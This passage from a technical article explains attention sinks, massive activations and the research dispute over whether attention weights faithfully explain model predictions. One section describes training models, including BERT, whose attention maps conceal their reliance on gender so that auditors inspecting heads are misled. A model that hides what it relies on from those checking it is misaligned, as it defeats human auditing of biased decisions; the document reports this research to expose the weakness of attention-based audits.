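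"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" uses perplexity to measure the effect of discarding a text's first tokens. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among five tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

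Xiao and colleagues trace this to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. The model puts the surplus on the first tokens, which every later position can see. If the first token has a weight of 0.9 and the program deletes it, the softmax multiplies every remaining weight by ten. The head then adds a large vector where it used to add almost nothing. Perplexity rose far less in some models than in Llama, however. In Falcon-7B, it rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

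To see how common sinks are, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average, over texts of 64 tokens:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
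| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The threshold of 0.3 is arbitrary, but the high figures for random tokens show that sinks do not depend on meaning. The figures for repeated tokens are zero because Mistral and LLaMA encode only the relative positions of tokens, so every position in a run of identical tokens has the same vector and none can stand out as a sink.

Gu and colleagues also trained small models of about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but did not appear when there was too little training data. Their location also depended on the data. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink mostly moved to the second position.

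### Massive activations

The sink token usually has a few extremely large values in its residual stream. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports coordinates thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a layer's output were this large. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and these tokens also drew most of the attention.

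These enormous activations barely change with the input. Setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear cut LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69 to 37 per cent, but setting them to their averages left it at 69. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as constants that the model needs. Normalisation helps to explain how, because it divides a vector by its size, so a vector with two enormous entries comes out almost the same whatever else it contains. The key computed from it is then nearly constant, and the model can learn queries that match it.

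In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that one or two early layers add the large values to the residual stream, mainly through their feed-forward networks, and that late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues found that a single coordinate of the feed-forward network's input controls whether the large values appear.

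However, sinks can form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. Changing the normalisation, for example, removed the massive activations and left the sinks. Attention weights are therefore a more reliable way to find sinks than large values in the residual stream. Massive activations may still contribute to sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama, which fits the idea that they help to create it.

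### A way for a head to do nothing

In most language models, the first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that puts nearly all its weight there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes heads that attend to relevant tokens when a trigger appears (active) and otherwise attend mostly to the first token (dormant). One head in Llama 2-7B, for instance, is active on code and dormant on ordinary prose.

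Interventions support this account, suggesting that the model needs a position to receive attention but doesn't need information from it. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, set the first token's value vector to zero and found a negligible loss of performance. In contrast, the model collapsed when Sun and colleagues zeroed massive activations. The results probably differ because zeroing the activations also changes the token's key, so attention has to go elsewhere, while zeroing the value leaves all the attention weights in that layer unchanged. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra trainable key whose value was fixed at zero, and the sink moved from the first token to this key with no loss in prediction quality.

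*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing single heads with high first-token scores hardly changed results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is weaker evidence because other heads may perform the same function as the removed one.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that some tasks require a sink. In the task it analyses, a text consists of a start token, ordinary tokens with random content and one trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero.

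The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, away from the trigger, a head gives a fixed share of its weight, say 0.3, to ordinary tokens. Its output there must be close to zero, and Ran-Milo shows that this forces the transformed vectors of many ordinary tokens to be close to zero too. But then the head cannot output their average at the trigger. The head must therefore put its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger, and that weight must approach 1 as the permitted error shrinks. With ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to 1, a head can give every token a weight of zero, and Ran-Milo constructs one that solves the task without a sink.

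The theorem covers only models made entirely of attention layers. For those with several layers, it guarantees a strong sink in at least one layer and at one position. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 per cent of heads have sinks, so the theorem shows that sinks can be necessary but does not explain why they are so common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose a broader explanation, that sinks limit how much each attention layer averages vectors from different positions, since too much averaging would make all positions alike.

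The first token seems to become the attention sink because of the causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later positions average many. The average of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length is about a tenth as long as one of them. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds that feed-forward layers detect this difference in length and amplify it, so the model can distinguish the first position even without a special start token.

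### Sinks that carry something

A head with an attention sink may still be active. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that DINOv2, a large vision transformer, has two kinds of sink that look alike on an attention map. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal ones, as the no-op account predicts. In deeper layers, other sinks had value vectors of ordinary length, so every position that attended to them received much the same substantial update, which the paper calls a broadcast.

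They tested the distinction by editing the model. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero changed little, but giving it an ordinary value was disruptive. Removing a broadcast sink's contribution did affect the model. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with another sink's had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's, so part of what it broadcasts may be generic rather than specific to the image.

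Language models that also process images have sinks among the image patches. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), these sinks received 29 to 77 per cent of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output. When the researchers blocked the sinks in four models, the attention moved to the sink in the text, and the share on the object in question stayed the same. An attention map of such a model can therefore be brightest on a background patch that contributes little.

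### Architectures with fewer sinks

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should reduce them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do this with one trainable number $b$ per head, which enters the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_m \exp(s_{im})},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score. With $b = 5$, the weights for "is" in "The capital of France is" would sum to 0.13 instead of 1, and the weight on "France" would fall from 0.55 to 0.07. The rest of the attention goes to $b$, which has no value vector. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next instead multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream. Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in their attention maps of either design.

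Other results are more mixed. MiniMax tested the gpt-oss approach but left it out of its final design, partly because the first token remained the main sink in some heads (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026). In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the detectable no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. Gu and colleagues removed sinks most cleanly, by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token independently. In a model with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of sink heads from 45 to 2.5 per cent but made predictions slightly worse (a loss of 3.10 instead of 3.07).

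### What sinks do to attention entropy

Suppose a head gives 0.96 of its attention to the first token and 0.01 to each of four words. Its entropy is 0.22 nats, or 1.25 effective tokens. The entropy would be the same if the 0.96 went to "France" instead, but if the first token is an attention sink, the head may be contributing almost nothing.

With a sink weight of $s$, the entropy of a row splits into two parts:

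$$H = \big[-s \ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)\big] + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. In the example the bracket is 0.17 nats. The last term adds 0.06, and that is the most it could add with four words. For a head with a strong sink, then, entropy mostly measures the sink's weight and says little about how the head divides its attention among the words.

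*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses low entropy to detect sinks that have moved away from the first token. A drop in a model's average entropy may therefore mean that more heads have gone idle, not that heads have become more selective. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) describes a related effect in models that encode several pieces of text separately. Each piece develops its own sink, and giving them one shared sink lowered the entropy.

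The simplest correction is to drop the sink and report $H_{\text{rest}}$. In the example this is 1.39 nats, the maximum for four words, which correctly describes how the head treats them. But it doesn't show how small the head's output is. Fu and colleagues show that if the sink's value is zero, a head's output is $(1-s)$ times the output it would have with the rescaled weights. Two heads with sink weights of 0.96 and 0.20 could therefore have the same corrected entropy even though the second adds a vector 20 times as long. Reporting $1-s$ beside the corrected entropy shows this difference. But if the sink is a broadcast, dropping it leaves out most of what the head does.

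Researchers must also find the sink before dropping it. According to *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), the first token is a special start marker in Llama-3.2-1B, but in Qwen2.5 it is the first word or a formatting token, so deleting it may delete content. In the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, the first position was the main sink less than 0.1 per cent of the time, according to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). Rescaling alone does not guard against the sink either. Li and colleagues tried versions of attention entropy that keep only the largest weights or only the first 256 positions, and both would normally keep a first-token sink.

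A second correction replaces each weight with the length of its weighted vector, $a_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$, and rescales these lengths to sum to 1. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 from the start of this section become 0.18 and 0.82. This correction needs no list of sinks, and it keeps sinks with large value vectors. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such sinks can dominate a head's output. But the entropy rises only from 0.33 to 0.48 nats and does not show that the main contributor has changed. Rescaling also hides the head's total contribution, as it does after dropping the sink.

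Lengths ignore direction as well. If a head gives weight 0.5 to each of two tokens with opposite vectors of equal length, each token seems to supply half of the output, but the output is zero. The constant $b_V$ also changes the length of every $f(x_j)$. Because the weights sum to 1, it adds the same vector, $b_V W_O$, to the head's output however attention is distributed, so a token's norm can include a contribution that attention doesn't affect.

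Measuring the length of the head's whole output avoids the cancellation problem, and *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) uses this measure as one of several ways to find inactive heads. However, the length no longer shows which tokens the output came from, and a long output may still have no effect on the prediction if later layers cancel it or don't use it.

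## The dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions

Sinks and value vectors are reasons to expect attention weights to mislead, but they don't show how often the weights do in practice. Several papers tested this directly from 2019 onwards. Most used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older network than the transformer, with a single attention layer on top. A BiLSTM processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called the hidden state, at each word. The attention layer gives every hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted hidden states and passes the sum to a small output layer. Each text therefore has one row of attention weights, whereas BERT produces 144 matrices of them.

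A heat map colours the word "was" in a review according to the attention weight on the hidden state at that position, but that hidden state can contain information from the entire review. Much of the dispute is about whether the weight on a hidden state can safely be treated as a weight on the word.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains predictions, words with high weights should also score highly on other measures of importance, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. They trained BiLSTMs to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital notes, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained simpler "averaging" networks, in which the vector at each position depends only on the word there.

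They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by input gradient and by how much deleting the word changed the prediction, then compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. The table gives the average $\tau$ for some of the tasks, with a range where the average differed between predicted classes.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and deletion | Averaging network: attention and gradient |
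|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.40 means that the two rankings order 70 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. For hockey and baseball, the figure is only 54 to 57 per cent.

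Jain and Wallace acknowledge that swaps among unimportant words can lower $\tau$, but point out that such noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and deletion. Gradients and deletion agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The high values for the averaging networks are also evidence against noise as the main cause, and suggest that attention becomes a poor guide when the network mixes words before weighting them.

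A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that Neely and colleagues later argued that such a comparison assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and that they found little correlation among a range of importance measures. Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or deletion as the truth. Their result shows that attention and the other measures can't all be good guides to the same thing, but leaves some doubt about which of them is unreliable.

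To see whether different attention would change the prediction, they first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed. Often the prediction hardly moved, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde a, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c |\tilde y_c - y_c| \leq \varepsilon.$$

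Here $a$ is the original row of weights, $y_c$ is the original probability of class $c$, and $\tilde a$ and $\tilde y_c$ are their altered versions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) reaches its maximum of 0.69 when two rows put their weight on entirely different words. The permitted change $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

In one negative film review, the model focused its attention on the word "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The search moved the attention to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Many other texts also had alternative attention distributions whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the original was close to the maximum. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, a few words seemed to determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them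 changed it.

An example with invented numbers shows how attention can move from "waste" to "was" with little effect on the prediction. Suppose the output layer gives the hidden state at "waste" a score of −5 and the hidden state at "was" a score of −4.5, because the BiLSTM has carried the negative sentiment into the hidden states of other words. With all the attention on "waste", the probability of a positive review is 0.007. With all of it on "was", the probability is 0.011. The prediction changes by less than 0.01, although the JSD between the two attention distributions is at its maximum. In an averaging network, "was" would have a score near 0, and the same shift in attention would raise the probability to about 0.5.

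### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticised the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, after training, so no trained model had produced the altered weights, and perhaps none would. The average review in the IMDb dataset has 179 words, which all feed into a single output number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave the right answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the binary classification tasks.

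Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same BiLSTM with attention fixed at an equal share for every word. If this model does as well as the original, the learned weights contribute little, so there is little for them to explain. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.004 on one news task and 0.008 on the other, which involved telling hockey from baseball. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The model's small need for attention probably accounts for the very low correlations on hockey and baseball in the earlier study. It may not account for those on CNN articles, since Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test question answering.

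"Attention is not not Explanation" reports results from a BiLSTM trained from eight random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. Attention varied surprisingly little on the film-review sentences. It varied a great deal on hospital notes that did not indicate diabetes, so finding a very different set of weights for those notes is less impressive than it looked. However, if retraining an equally good model can produce a different attention map, a user needs some further reason to trust the one at hand.

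Wiegreffe and Pinter froze the BiLSTM's attention weights and used them in a simpler network that processes each word without context. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. The table compares the F1 scores from these weights with those from uniform weights, weights the simpler network learned itself, and weights from an adversarial BiLSTM, described with the next test.

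| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, uniform | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

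On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. But this tests whether the weights mark useful words, not whether the BiLSTM relied on those words. If a person highlighted the emotional words in each review by hand, the highlights would probably help the simple network too, even though they would contain no information about the BiLSTM.

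**Adversarial training.** To find alternative weights that a real model would produce, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\tilde y, y) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\tilde a \parallel a),$$

where TVD is the change in prediction that Jain and Wallace had limited to $\varepsilon$, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different attention. The second model had to use one set of parameters for every text, so it had much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

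The adversary still succeeded, though less dramatically. Adversarial models whose attention differed from the originals' by an average JSD of at least 0.4 matched their F1 scores on all four tasks, and predicted probabilities differed by only 0.014 to 0.036 on average. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that attention is easy to manipulate, but say the earlier paper considerably exaggerated the effect. They also stress that the adversary's weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network.

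Their full results support Jain and Wallace somewhat more than this summary does. On IMDb, one adversarial model had a JSD of 0.615, near the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905, slightly higher than the original's. So a single trained model can attend to almost entirely different words from the original across a whole dataset and classify just as well. On the diabetes task, an adversarial model with a similar JSD (0.646) had an F1 score of 0.690, compared with the original's 0.775, so the choice of words did matter there.

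The original claim of a weak correlation in BiLSTMs still holds, as does the claim that alternative attention weights exist, although how different these weights can be depends on the task. Jain and Wallace's broad conclusion that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations is too strong. It does not fit their own results for averaging networks or positive diabetes cases, and the BiLSTM's weights evidently contain information about which words are useful.

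### What each side means by explanation

Jain and Wallace hold that an explanation identifies the inputs responsible for the output. On this view, if an attention map centred on "waste" and one centred on "was" both yield the same prediction, neither can be *the* reason for it. They acknowledge that the model's attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a text may contain several sufficient reasons, of which attention shows one.

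Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that people offer attention as *an* explanation, and that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They cite definitions that require an explanation only to be a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. Under these definitions, the alternative maps are not an objection, and the proper test is to ask people whether the maps make sense. Neither paper includes such a test. Wiegreffe and Pinter also consider a stricter definition, under which an explanation must show how the model links inputs to outputs. They accept that, under this definition, very different maps for the same prediction are a problem for anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation.

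"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that attention weights do not give a unique account of how a BiLSTM reached its answer, and both leave open the possibility that the weights are informative on some tasks. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how strict the standard for an explanation should be. Someone who wants to know why a model behaved as it did needs a faithful explanation, and both papers advise caution about treating attention weights as one.

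### Removing the parts with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the output layer, not whether those states stand for words. They set some of the attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and recorded whether the model's decision changed. Their models sorted questions into ten topics and reviews into five or ten ratings. Some applied attention to words, and others applied it to words and then to whole sentences.

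Removing the item with the most attention usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item did. When it did not, the two items tended to have similar weights. These results support attention as an explanation, but the effects were often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, neither removal changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. In 8 to 12 per cent, removing the top item changed it and removing the random item did not. Part of the reason is redundancy, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic.

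Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared the order of the attention weights with a random order and with the order of the gradients, the derivatives of the output with respect to each attention weight. Attention usually beat the random order but lost to the gradients. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

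The simplest case helps explain this result. There the output is $\sum_j a_j s_j$, where $s_j$ is the score the output layer gives to hidden state $j$. The derivative with respect to $a_j$ is $s_j$, so the gradient measures how the hidden state bears on the answer. The attention weight leaves this out, just as it leaves out value vectors in a transformer. The product $a_j s_j$ is the item's exact contribution to the output. Ranking by the product of weight and gradient often did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

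The amount of mixing across words before the attention layer made a large difference. In recurrent models, the decision often stayed the same until most of the hidden states had been removed. It changed much sooner in models where each vector drew only on nearby words, and sooner still in models with no mixing. With no mixing, ranking by attention was about as good as ranking by gradient, or better. This fits the pattern in Jain and Wallace's averaging networks, and it matters for transformers because they mix words at every layer.

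### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, approached the problem from the point of view of an auditor. They objected that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights could never mislead anyone, because no model produces them. So they trained models whose real attention weights conceal what they use. Let $m$ be the total attention on a list of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms". Training adds a penalty of

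$$-\lambda \ln(1 - m)$$

to the usual error. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.69 when forbidden words get half the attention and 0.01 when they get a hundredth.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3 per cent of its attention on gendered words and was 96.4 per cent accurate. With a penalty on attention to those words, that share fell to 0.08 per cent and accuracy stayed at 96.4 per cent. A model trained without access to gender reached only 93.3 per cent, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using gender.

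Pruthi and colleagues found two ways a model can use forbidden words while giving them low attention weights. A BiLSTM can copy information from those words into the hidden states of neighbouring words before attention is applied. On a task where pronouns gave away the answer, the trained BiLSTM still got more than 99 per cent of cases right when the researchers set the weights on those pronouns to zero. A model that doesn't mix information between words can't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the forbidden words, which made up for their low weights.

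Three graduate students then looked at biographies highlighted according to the attention weights of three BiLSTMs, all about 96 per cent accurate and all reliant on gender. They judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention, but none of those from the penalised model or from a model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. However, they rated the last model's highlights, which often fell on a single uninformative word, at only 1.00 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention and 2.67 for the penalised model. The sample was very small, although the students' answers agreed almost perfectly.

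These results mean that a low attention weight on "she" is not evidence that a hiring model ignores gender, at least if the people who trained it had a reason to want the weight low. The results do not show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention.

### What carries over to transformers

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that this debate largely concerned encoder models that classify text. The correlations and decision changes above come from small networks with one attention layer, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers from a language model with hundreds of heads. Serrano and Smith themselves warn that multi-head self-attention could behave differently.

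Pruthi and colleagues repeated the deception experiment with BERT and got the same result. They restricted its attention so that forbidden and permitted words could not exchange information, and only the CLS token could draw on both. On the biographies, the average attention from CLS to gendered words fell from 13.9 to 0.01 per cent, while accuracy stayed at 97.2 per cent. The method can also deceive an auditor who examines each head separately. When they penalised whichever head gave the forbidden words the most attention, the highest attention from any head to those words fell from 99.7 to below 0.001 per cent.

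The choice of task may also have made attention look worse than it is. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report an argument by Vashishth and colleagues that attention matters far less when classifying a single text than in tasks with two sequences, such as translation. Results from Pruthi and colleagues' English-to-German system support this. Making its attention uniform lowered its score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5. Attention in translation could still be manipulated, but stronger manipulation lowered BLEU more. Penalising attention to the correct source words reduced their share from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent and lowered BLEU by only 0.7 points, while pushing their share down to 1.1 per cent lowered it by 3.8 points.

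### Different weights with the same output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more tokens than the value vectors of a transformer's attention head have dimensions, many different rows of attention weights usually give exactly the same head output.

Suppose an attention head's value vectors have only one number each, and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, and the weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) give 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The first set of weights favours the outer tokens and the second favours the middle one, but later layers receive the same output from the head in both cases. The two sets differ by a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and adding any such multiple changes neither the sum of the weights nor the output.

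In general, changing the attention weights leaves a head's output the same if the changes sum to zero and the sum of the value vectors, weighted by those changes, is also zero. For $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d_h$ numbers, these are at most $d_h + 1$ independent conditions on $n$ numbers, so at least $n - d_h - 1$ independent directions of change remain. BERT has $d_h = 64$, so a text of 512 tokens, the longest it accepts, leaves at least 447 such directions. The softmax makes every weight positive, so the weights can always move slightly in any of these directions without becoming negative, though only very slightly when one token has nearly all the attention.

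Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention to remove this ambiguity. It subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In the example, both rows become (0, 0.2, 0.4), where the first weight is zero because the first token's value is zero. On Wikipedia passages, ordinary and effective attention in BERT were identical up to 64 tokens and became less alike as the passages grew longer. Effective attention lacked the large peak on separator tokens in the middle layers, which agrees with the evidence from value vectors that attention to these tokens has little effect.

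Effective attention has drawbacks as an explanation. Its weights need not sum to 1 (they sum to 0.6 in the example), and some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction called "efficient" attention, whose weights are never negative and always sum to 1.

A more serious objection to the proof itself is that, like Jain and Wallace's search, it treats attention weights as numbers that can be changed freely. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a head has to compute them from queries and keys, and finds that whether the output determines the weights depends heavily on how many dimensions the keys have. A rough count of dimensions shows why. If the keys of a 512-token text are fixed, varying a query of 64 numbers can produce only a 64-dimensional family of rows, while the set of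 all possible rows has 511 dimensions. The head therefore cannot produce most of the alternatives that Brunner and colleagues describe. Their proof still shows that a head's output does not require the particular weights on the attention map, but not that the trained head could easily have produced others.

### How words mix with depth

Treating attention to a hidden state as attention to a word is also a problem in transformers. In the first layer, an attention weight on the position of "France" is a weight on the embedding of "France". By layer 10, nine earlier layers have each added information from the whole text to the vector at that position.

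Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT with 408 sentence pairs, which averaged 58 tokens each. They computed the gradient of each vector with respect to every input token, and defined a token's contribution as its share of the total gradient length. The median contribution of the token at a vector's own position was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the original one at 30 per cent of positions.

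A share of 10.7 per cent is still about six times what an even split among 58 tokens would give. A trained linear map could also identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time, choosing among the tokens of the same text. The label "France" on a column of a late attention map is therefore correct but incomplete. High attention to that position could bring in information about "capital" or about the sentence as a whole. Attention rollout is meant to account for this mixing by tracing it back through the layers.

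### One task, many attention patterns

A transformer's attention may also fail to reflect the structure of its task. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets (Dyck languages). After "[()", the only valid closing bracket is "]", because the round pair is already closed. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets and looks at the top one. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by concentrating on the last unmatched bracket.

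Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task without any such pattern. Under certain assumptions about the first layer, it is enough for the contributions of each matching pair to cancel, so that if "(" adds some vector to the second layer's output, ")" adds its opposite. This works even if attention is completely uniform. After a start token and "[()", a uniform head gives each of the four positions a weight of 0.25, but only the unmatched "[" affects the prediction because the value vectors of "(" and ")" cancel.

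Standard training also produced many attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starting points and compared their attention matrices on the same string by summing the squared differences between weights. The average difference was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random matrices. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, and most of their patterns did not resemble a stack. When the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple form that gave only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference fell to 0.24, so the variety of patterns depends a good deal on how constrained the model is.

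The different patterns don't by themselves make attention unfaithful, because two models may solve the task in different ways and each map might describe its own model correctly. The uniform solution is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, since its map doesn't show how the model works. People often know how a task ought to be done and read that method into an attention map, an inference the experiments rule out. Wen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect interpretable patterns or judge a model by one component alone, but they don't claim that such patterns never occur.

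### Attention or input saliency

Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone should use attention to find important words when other methods were designed for that purpose. They observe that papers on attention as explanation rarely state who the explanation is for. In most cases the user seems to be a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered, and who therefore needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Input saliency methods suit this user because they score each input word by its effect on the output, taking into account the whole computation from the embeddings to the prediction, while an attention weight describes only one step in the middle. Researchers had even been judging attention by its agreement with gradients, which they could have used as the explanation instead.

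A gradient measures the model's sensitivity to an input, whereas saliency in the narrow sense is how much the actual input contributed to the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives an estimate of saliency. If the output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 5$, the model is more sensitive to $x_1$, but the whole output of 5 comes from $x_2$. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass and about one line of code, so attention's convenience is a weak argument for using it as an explanation.

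Bastings and Filippova's argument for using saliency methods instead of attention is persuasive as long as those methods are faithful, and they don't endorse a particular one. They note that deleting words can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, some gradient methods give unreliable results, and a score for each word can't show how words interact. They also consider studying what attention heads do a worthwhile research goal.

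Newer evidence makes the case for gradients less clear. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient explanations on seven language models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, by checking whether the words each explanation selected mattered more than randomly chosen ones. In the deletion test, explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method. Most of the 18 were gradient explanations, which gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence and ignored the relevant content. Attention's performance also varied. In one set of results for GPT-2, it beat random selections 44 per cent of the time on long film reviews and 71 per cent on news.

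Gradients agreed well with deletion in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, so the ranking of gradients and attention may depend on the kind of model, and perhaps also on the test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because conclusions about it can vary across tasks and models. For now, developers have better reason to check an explanation on their own model and task than to prefer gradients or attention in general.

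### Do heat maps help people trust the right predictions?

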